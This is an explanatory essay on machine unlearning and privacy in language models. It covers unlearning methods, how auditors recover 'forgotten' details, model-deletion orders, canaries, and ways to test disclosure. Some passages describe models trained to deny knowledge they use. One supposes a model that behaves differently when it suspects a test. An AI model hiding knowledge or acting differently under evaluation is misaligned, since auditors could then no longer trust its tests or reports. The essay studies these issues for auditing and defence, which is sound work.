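The developer minimises L_forget + λ × L_retain, where L_forget is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the text to be forgotten, L_retain measures the damage to the model's performance on everything else, and λ sets the weight given to that damage.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the log probability it lowers can keep falling without limit as the probability approaches zero. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a model that had collapsed from too much unlearning answered a question about an invented author's books with "keen keen keen keen". A model that had never seen the author's details gave a fluent but wrong answer, naming a book that doesn't exist.

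They also found that retrained models still give some of the removed passages a fairly high probability, because other data makes those passages predictable. Making every removed passage as improbable as possible therefore goes further than retraining would. For the process sheet, it could also give away the firm's temperature range by making those temperatures conspicuously improbable.

*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) reduces the pressure on a passage as its probability falls. Let *r* be the passage's current probability divided by its probability in the original model. It follows from the formula that Di Gennaro and colleagues give that NPO multiplies each gradient-ascent step by

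2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β)

where β is a setting the developer chooses. At the start *r* is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods do the same thing. With β = 1, once the passage has become a hundred times less probable, the multiplier is about 0.02 and the method has almost stopped. Lu and colleagues object that NPO still rewards improbable text, which includes gibberish.

Di Gennaro and colleagues propose a more definite rule, which is to stop once most of the forgotten tokens no longer dominate the model's most likely alternatives. This limits the probability that the model reproduces the whole passage exactly. Suppose 90% of the tokens each have a probability of at most 50%. For a 50-token passage from the clinic notes, the limit is 0.5^45, or about 3 in 100 trillion. For a 10-token address, it is 0.5^9, or about 0.2%, and at that limit a stalker's program could obtain the address in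 roughly 500 queries. A developer would need a much stricter setting for short secrets.

Other methods change the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called a *representation*, to the next. In *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), the developer trains the model to disturb its representations of the forget set while keeping its representations of other text close to their original values. This probably works better for removing a whole subject than for removing one patient's notes, because the notes use much the same language as other writing about therapy.

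### Removal and suppression

Some methods that researchers call unlearning don't change the model's weights. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds. Prompt-based methods garble a question about the forgotten subject, or add text that steers the model away from it. Decoding-based methods change how the system chooses tokens. In one version, engineers build a second model that has memorised the data to be forgotten and subtract its scores from the main model's, so that the tokens the second model favours become unlikely.

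Adding instructions to a model and filtering its outputs are both forms of *suppression*, because the model still contains the information. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the instructions or filter.

Changing the weights doesn't guarantee removal either. One method trains a model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the data it should forget, which may teach it that answer without removing the data. Lu and colleagues point out that such refusals can also reveal who asked to be forgotten. Auditors have recovered supposedly forgotten details from models that underwent this and several other kinds of unlearning.

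Suppression is still useful as a first step, because a developer can block something on the day a complaint arrives and lift the block if the complaint turns out to be false.

### When other facts imply the deleted one

Deleting a fact from a model may achieve little if the model can infer it from other facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Harry Potter books. A developer removes the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, but not the fact that Arthur and Molly Weasley are the parents of both.

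An identity number doesn't have this problem because, as Hu and colleagues point out, nobody can infer a person's social insurance number from their birthday or from someone else's number. If a developer removes every trace of the number, it can't be worked out from the data that remains.

The memo is at the other extreme if many newspapers have reported it. A model retrained without the memo would still learn from the articles that the heater firm knew about the burns. By the usual standard, this retraining counts as perfect unlearning, even though the model still contains the fact the firm wanted to hide. This is reasonable, because the firm has no good claim to have the news removed from a model. The address and the process sheet are in between. The woman's forum post and the photograph of her front door together reveal her address, and published chemistry may suggest part of the recipe.

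Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well six unlearning methods stand up to indirect questions in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*. They measured what percentage of its original accuracy a model lost, so 100 would mean it no longer answered anything correctly. The table shows results for three methods on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Direct question | Chain of facts | Reasoning back from a false consequence | Ruling out alternatives |
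|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 88.6 | 33.3 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 26.8 | 31.4 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 10.6 | 81.3 |

A developer who tested NPO only with direct questions would greatly overestimate how well it worked. No single kind of indirect question was hardest for every method, so a fair test needs several kinds.

Qian and colleagues then tried to recover answers that the models seemed to have forgotten. After gradient ascent on the same model, choosing tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one recovered 42.4% of the answers to direct questions and 56.3% of the answers to multi-step questions. Storing the weights less precisely, as people often do to save memory, recovered 85.7% and 88.5%. Guesswork may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of question. A question about which continent someone comes from has far fewer possible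 answers than one about their country.

Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of recovery by removing supporting facts too. Their method first searches the model for chains of facts that lead to the target. It then chooses a *minimum cut*, the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain it found, where facts the model is surer of weigh more. Removing Ron's links to his parents, but not Ginny's, might be enough to stop the model from inferring that Ron and Ginny are siblings.

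They tested this on the 100 Harry Potter facts that had the most supporting chains. The table gives the results for Gemma 4 31B, unlearned using NPO with a retain set. "Neighbouring facts" are other facts about the same characters or people close to them.

| Facts the researchers tried to remove | How far the supporting chains weakened (1 is best) | Answers on neighbouring facts that stayed the same |
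|---|---|---|
| The target only | 0.387 | 92.6% |
| The target and every supporting fact found | 0.999 | 19.6% |
| The target and the minimum cut | 0.583 | 84.4% |

Removing everything broke the chains but badly damaged the model's knowledge of the characters. The minimum cut avoided most of that damage but left many chains usable. It did better on Qwen3.5-27B, scoring 0.883 and leaving 89.1% of neighbouring answers unchanged. But a developer could receive thousands of requests, and on that model the average score across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 to 0.73 when the number of targets rose from 50 to 200.

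The scores also depend on how confidently the model answers questions about each supporting fact, so a determined user might still recover the target even when the score is high.

Removing supporting facts can also be unfair to other people. To stop a model from inferring the woman's address, a developer might have to remove true information that a local newspaper lawfully published. The developer would do better to remove the leaked database entry and train the model to refuse requests for private addresses, including those it could infer.

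### Orders to destroy a model

The bluntest way to remove information is to destroy the model that contains it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to do this, a remedy lawyers call *algorithmic disgorgement*. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* defines it as destroying models "tainted by illegality". The FTC first used it in 2019, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*.

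In January 2021 the FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum, a photo app company accused of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping photos after users had closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the models it had built from users' photos. In 2023 the FTC proposed an order requiring the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete both the images from its facial recognition system and any algorithms developed from them. The reasoning, according to EPIC's *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*, is that a business should not keep profiting from a model it built on illegally obtained data.

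The FTC has since become more cautious. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the agency to review orders that burden AI innovation, and the FTC set aside its order against the AI writing service Rytr (Hogan Lovells, *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*). On 30 March 2026, it announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required no deletion. Commissioner Mark Meador that day described such deletions as "the more extreme measures", but said that all options were still available (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

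The OkCupid case resembles the problem of absorbed information because the data was held by a company the users hadn't given it to. In 2014 OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company whose founder had asked for them. OkCupid didn't tell the users, and its privacy policy ruled out such sharing. The FTC didn't accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. Even so, Clarifai certified in April 2026, about 12 years after receiving the photos, that it had deleted them, and it told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them (The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*).

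Destroying a facial recognition model built from disputed photos is easier to justify than destroying a general language model over one process sheet. But a business that fine-tuned a chatbot on the stolen clinic notes could fairly be told to destroy that version and return to the original model, since it would lose little beyond the fine-tuning.

### What a model can no longer recognise

Removing the process sheet from a model prevents the model from leaking it, but also from recognising it. Suppose an engineer at a rival firm pastes in a stolen copy with the owner's name removed and asks how to scale up the process. If the model had absorbed the sheet along with some sign that it was stolen, it might decline. Without that knowledge, it would probably assume the process was the engineer's own and help. It could still do so because unlearning the sheet doesn't remove the general chemistry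 needed to follow it.

The loss is smaller for the clinic notes, because a model can tell from their content that they are private.

A developer could make up for the loss with a separate system that stores hashes of protected documents and checks what users paste in. A hash of a whole document no longer matches if the engineer changes one word, so the system would have to store hashes of many short passages. But hashes of short texts are easy to reverse. Someone who stole the hash of the woman's address could compute the hash of every address in the country until one matched. The developer should therefore not store a hash of her address, and should rely on the model's general refusal to give out private addresses. The chemical firm might accept the risk, because its recipe is much harder to guess and a rival may already have a copy.

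## How an outsider could check

Suppose the clinic complains about its notes and the developer replies that it has solved the problem. The developer could mean that the notes are gone from the model, that the model never discloses them, or that they never affect its answers, and an outsider would need different evidence to check each claim.

| The developer's claim | Useful evidence | What a tester needs |
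|---|---|---|
| The notes are gone | Determined attempts to recover them, compared with attempts on a model that never saw them | The model's weights |
| The model never discloses them | A very large number of realistic requests | Ordinary access, and a way to recognise the notes |
| They never affect its answers | A comparison of answers with and without the notes in the training data | The developer's help with training |

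Evidence that a model no longer contains the notes also supports the claims that it doesn't use or disclose them, but a model that never discloses the notes may still contain and use them.

### Whether the information is gone

In August 2026, Hu and colleagues published an audit of five unlearning methods. They invented 400 people and gave each a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. They fine-tuned two small models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, on questions and answers about these people until the models had memorised them. Then they used the unlearning methods to remove a few of the details and tried to recover what had been removed. As auditors, they had the weights and the questions but not the answers, and they knew which method had been used on each model.

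Each kind of detail has its own measure of error. The error for a postcode is the share of its six characters that are wrong. For a year of birth, it grows with the distance from the right year and reaches 100% at 20 years.

Two numbers describe the result. *Effectiveness*, α, is the model's average error when someone asks about the forgotten details in the ordinary way, so a high α means the model seems to have forgotten. *Robustness*, β, is the average error after an auditor has tried to recover the details. The difference, α − β, is how much the auditor recovered. A better auditor could always push β lower, so a published β shows only how well the model has resisted the attempts made so far.

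The worst result came from gradient ascent combined with a penalty for changing the model's other answers. When asked for a postcode it had been trained to forget, the DeepSeek model produced strings of meaningless digits, so α was 100%. But Hu and colleagues recovered nearly 97% of the postcode information from the scores the model gave to each possible letter and digit, so β was about 3%. Unlearning had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the ranking, so they could be identified by their low scores.

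That 97% comes from only five people's postcodes, or 30 characters, so it amounts to one wrong character. But Hu and colleagues also trained a model without the forgotten details, and the same technique recovered no more from it than guessing would, so the result was not luck.

Another method trained the models to reply that they didn't know. The table gives the average errors before and after the auditors tried to recover the information.

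| Forgotten detail | DeepSeek-7B, before | DeepSeek-7B, after | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 85% | 10% | 85% | 40% |
| Year of birth | 82% | 3% | 57% | 8% |
| Postcode | 47% | 13% | 100% | 30% |
| Social insurance number | 53% | 33% | 62% | 27% |

Random guessing among the eight blood types would be wrong 87.5% of the time, so both models appeared to have forgotten the answers when asked an ordinary question, although they still contained most of them.

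Negative preference optimisation resisted recovery best, but it also left traces. A shortlist of the postcodes to which the model gave the highest probability came closer to the right one than a random shortlist of the same length. Across the methods, the settings that resisted recovery often damaged the model's other abilities.

These models learned the details through 30 rounds of fine-tuning, whereas the woman's address may appear only once among the trillions of tokens used to train a large model. The audit therefore can't show how much a commercial model would retain. But it does show that a model's failure to answer the question doesn't prove that the developer removed the information.

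Storing a model's weights less precisely has recovered forgotten answers in other research, but by itself it recovered little here. An auditor who used only this technique would have passed models that still contained most of the details.

Most people who want the woman's address will not have the model's weights. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested what someone could recover just by asking. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on facts about 200 invented authors and used four unlearning methods to make it forget two of those authors. A second AI model wrote adversarial questions, designed to get the information out, and revised those that failed. A third model judged the answers.

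Three of the four unlearning methods scored above 0.9 out of 1 on a standard measure, which compares a model's responses to ordinary questions with those of a model that never saw the two authors. Yet the adversarial questions succeeded at average rates between 72.8% and 84.3%, compared with 87.5% for a model with no unlearning.

The exact rates are doubtful. The test used 40 questions about two people, and a partial leak counted as a success. A person checked ten of the judge's verdicts and found seven correct. In one case, the judge reported a leak when the model had said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, but they were a florist and a game developer. Testing a model that had never seen information about the authors would help to show how often the judge mistakes a guess for a leak.

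The results depended heavily on the choice of test. When Gupta and colleagues translated the ordinary questions into seven other languages, only 33 of 1,116 answers leaked anything, though they measured leaks differently for this test. A developer that had tested only translations could have reported success.

The result of a check also depends on the measure used. One unlearning method leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a learned signal to each prompt. As the number of authors to forget rose from 2 to 20, its score fell from 64.1% to 59.5% on the measure its inventors had used, but from 0.266 to about 0.001 on the standard measure. An outsider should therefore choose the measure before seeing the developer's results.

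*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) looks at what unlearning changes inside a model. TRIAGE measures how sensitive the weights are, before and after unlearning, to text on the subject to be forgotten, text on neighbouring subjects that the model should keep, and general text. If a method removed only its target, the change in sensitivity would be large for the target text and small for the other two.

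Researchers applied 12 methods to Llama 3.1 8B to make it forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Three methods changed almost nothing. Four disturbed general text about as much as the hazardous material or more, and another four affected neighbouring subjects at least as much as the hazardous material. Only RMU affected the hazardous material most. It changed that material by 7.05% and neighbouring subjects by 6.04%.

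Ataee and Triantafillou then gave the models a small amount of further training to see whether the lost knowledge would return. The five models that had changed a lot on the target but little on general text regained between 5.9 and 30.2 percentage points of accuracy. Models with widespread damage regained at most 1.2 points, because they had largely stopped working. An auditor who sees no recovery should therefore check that the model can still answer other questions.

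TRIAGE would be more useful for checking the removal of a whole subject than of one address. If a developer says it has removed all knowledge of a subject and TRIAGE finds no change, the clinic or anyone else has good reason to be suspicious. But removing a few records may require very little change. A large change doesn't prove removal, since suppression could also cause one.

### What a clean test proves

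To check that a model never discloses the woman's address, a tester can ask for it many times. Suppose 10,000 requests all fail. If each request had a probability *p* of producing the address, and the requests were independent, they would all fail with probability

(1 − *p*)^10,000

This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.03%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 0.03%. For *n* clean trials, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

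A rate of 0.03% would allow 3,000 disclosures in ten million such requests. At that rate, a stalker whose program sent 3,000 requests would have a 59% chance of getting the address. To bring the limit down to one in ten million, the tester would need about 30 million trials without a disclosure.

The limit also applies only to the kind of request the tester sent. Ten thousand polite questions reveal little about how the model responds to adversarial ones. If the tester sends one request about each of 10,000 patients, the limit applies to the average patient. For any particular patient, one request that produces no disclosure rules out only disclosure rates above 95%.

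The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as it does with real users. That may be wrong if the model can recognise a test, for instance from unnaturally worded requests.

A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently. But suppose, as an invented worst case, that a model suspects a test in 96% of 10,000 trials and withholds the address every time it does. Only the other 400 trials would be informative, and the tester wouldn't know which ones they were. The limit would rise from 0.03% to about 0.75%.

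Outsiders have the advantage that they can send requests from ordinary accounts and word them like other customers' requests. The developer could also run a program that counts disclosures in real conversations. That would provide the most realistic evidence, but the program would have to search users' chats.

### Canaries and exposure

A *canary* is a made-up secret planted to reveal a leak. The online shop could add an invented customer with a random nine-digit account number to its database. If a model later produced that number next to the invented name, the shop would know that its database, or a copy, had been in the training data. Nobody could have inferred the number from other sources, as they could with a real address.

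Carlini, Liu and colleagues proposed a way to measure how strongly a model has memorised a canary in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). The tester lists every value the canary could have had, and ranks them by how probable the model finds each one. The canary's *exposure* is

log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

where |R| is the number of possible values and *rank* is the canary's place in the list. There are a billion nine-digit numbers, counting those that start with zero, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the model ranks the planted number first, log₂(1) is 0, so the exposure is about 30 bits. If the number comes thousandth, the exposure is about 20 bits. If it comes halfway down, the exposure is 1 bit.

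Each bit halves the number of guesses that someone using the model's ranking would need. A model that never saw the number could rank it anywhere in the list, so the chance of reaching *k* bits by luck is about 2^−*k*, or about one in a thousand for 10 bits.

Exposure can detect memorisation long before a model discloses anything. A model could rank the planted number first among a billion and still give it such a tiny probability that ordinary users would almost never see it. However, the tester needs the model's probabilities, which developers don't always provide. Ranking a billion numbers is also slow, but a tester can compare the planted number with a random sample instead. If the model gives it a higher probability than all 1,000 numbers in a sample, its exposure is probably around 10 bits or more.

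A canary works only if someone plants it before the leak, so it can't help the clinic with notes that hackers have already taken. Its absence from a model's output is also weaker evidence than its presence, because the model may have trained on the shop's database and memorised other customers' details but not the invented customer's.

### Two million planted secrets

In 2026 HD Moore, a researcher at the security company Dragos, used canaries to test companies that run AI models for others. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports three breaches, stolen prompts, and providers that had ignored privacy settings.

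Moore sent about two million prompts to AI services between July and November. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), each prompt contained a unique web address and fake login keys for an empty account on Amazon's cloud service. Nobody had a legitimate reason to open the address or try the keys. When someone did, it showed which prompt that person had read, and so which service had received it.

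*Des secrets confiés à des IA exploités par des inconnus* (Adrien, 2026) reports that strangers tried some of the keys within hours. Someone in China opened one of the addresses 24 days after Moore sent it. Some addresses received visits days later even though Moore chose "zero data retention", a setting meant to stop providers from storing prompts. Some American providers had also passed prompts on to other organisations, including some in China.

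Many of these companies get work through OpenRouter, a service that forwards customers' requests to whichever provider runs the model they want. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that OpenRouter had dropped three providers. OpenRouter also stopped listing 125 endpoints (access points for particular models) as eligible for zero data retention. It removed some of them from the list only as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

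The experiment tested AI service providers, not whether models memorise text. The fake keys were in prompts, and people or programs got them from stored or intercepted text, so no model had to memorise them. To test memorisation, Moore would have had to wait until a developer trained a model on the prompts and then look for the keys in its answers.

The results still matter to third parties. If a woman tells a chatbot about her brother's addiction, a thief who hacks the provider could read her message even if no model ever trains on it. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a warning that a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". A provider where no canary was triggered isn't necessarily safe either, since a thief could copy a prompt without trying the key in it.

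### Whether the information affects other answers

Suppose the developer claims that the clinic notes never influence hiring advice. As with the process sheet, the most direct test would be to train one model with the notes and one without, then compare how they rate the same job applications. But two training runs produce slightly different models even with identical data, so the tester would need to train several of each, which nobody will do with a large model to check one clinic's notes.

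A developer could run a cheaper experiment within a single training run:

1. Invent 1,000 people, and write a therapy note and a job application for each.
2. Toss a coin for each person to decide whether the note goes into the training data.
3. After training, ask the model to rate all 1,000 applications.
4. Compare the average rating of the people whose notes went in with the average for everyone else.

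Because a coin flip determines each person's group, a clear difference between the averages must come from the notes. Suppose ratings on a ten-point scale typically vary by one point from person to person. With about 500 people in each group, the difference between the averages would be uncertain by about 0.12 points either way. If the developer found a difference of half a point, it could no longer claim that the model ignores therapy notes. If it found no clear difference, it could say only that any average effect is small.

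The invented names must not belong to real people, or the developer would be teaching its model false diagnoses about them. The experiment may understate the danger to real patients, because they appear in other documents that help the model connect a note with an applicant.

Asking the model what influenced it is much less reliable. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying they had it. One set of models gave replies that fitted a female user, but denied knowing the user's sex. The researchers then gave an AI auditor various techniques for finding the hidden knowledge, many of which beat simple baselines. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew that each model had a secret and roughly what kind it was. An auditor checking for any influence from any stolen document has a much harder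 task.

Auditors can also examine a model's internal activity while it answers. *Cascade* (Yu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) argues that information can remain recoverable from this activity after the model has stopped including it in answers. The paper defines a secret's identifiability as the best result any recovery technique could achieve, and acknowledges that this can't be calculated directly because nobody knows which technique is best. An auditor who finds no trace of the clinic notes therefore can't rule out that a better technique would find one.

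Even if an auditor found a trace of a patient's diagnosis in the model's activity, the diagnosis might not have affected her rating. To show an effect, the auditor would have to alter that activity and see whether the rating changes, but the alteration might disturb other things too.

Internal and external tests can also give conflicting results. Ataee and Triantafillou compared how selectively their 12 methods had changed the weights with how selectively they had reduced the model's accuracy, and found essentially no correlation. One method changed the weights far more for neighbouring subjects than for its target, yet the model's accuracy on those subjects fell by only 6.6%. They can't tell whether the internal change was harmless or the accuracy test missed some damage, because nobody has an independent record of where a model stores information.

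### Checking for a secret without holding it

An auditor checking whether a model reveals the clinic notes seems to need the notes, but sharing them would disclose them to another stranger. Researchers have the same problem. Hu and colleagues invented their 400 people largely because privacy law prevents anyone from releasing real personal details for such tests.

Notes about invented patients can show whether a developer's method for removing confidential information works. The developer could train the model on notes about 200 invented patients along with the rest of the data, and later remove them in the same way as the real notes. The auditor, who is free to read the invented notes, then tries to recover them from the model. If all 200 attempts fail, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the same attempts would recover no more than about 1.5% of such notes. This is good evidence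 about the method, but a real patient's notes might be longer, or on more websites, and so harder to remove.

A *sealed comparison* tests whether the model reveals the real notes, without showing the notes to the developer or the model's weights to the clinic. The clinic loads its notes and the developer loads its model onto a computer that neither can inspect. A program that both have checked tries to extract the notes from the model, compares the output with the originals, and releases only a short result, such as the number of notes it recovered.

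Even short results can reveal confidential information if people can request enough of them. Suppose the program reported whether the woman's address was in any list a person submitted. By halving the list each time, that person could find her address among a million in 20 queries. The clinic and the developer should therefore agree on the tests in advance and run them once.

In the audit of the 400 invented people, the auditors had the questions but not the answers. As a further safeguard, an auditor can likewise try to extract the woman's address without knowing it and let the program score the attempts. The attempts should stay on the sealed computer too, since they might include her real address or someone else's.

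The person concerned can also run a test, because she already knows the secret. The woman can ask a chatbot where she lives, but she should not put her address in the question, since Moore's experiment showed that strangers sometimes read prompts. If a hundred attempts don't reveal her address, the upper limit on the chance that another attempt would is about 3%, which is not very reassuring. If the chatbot refuses every time, she still won't know whether her address is in the weights.

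The developer could offer her a much stronger test. After confirming her identity, it could send thousands of requests to a version of the model without its refusal training, and tell her only whether the address she registered came up. Without the identity check, a stalker could register a guess and have the developer confirm it. A patient might prefer that a data protection authority arrange the test, so she doesn't have to tell the developer she was in therapy.

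The chemical firm can test a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, using the original process sheet, without showing the sheet to anyone. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the firm would have to send part of the recipe as a prompt, so it should first get a written promise of confidentiality or insist on a sealed comparison.

An auditor who checks whether a model still retains the memo may learn that the heater burns children, so the audit agreement must also leave the auditor free to tell the safety regulator.
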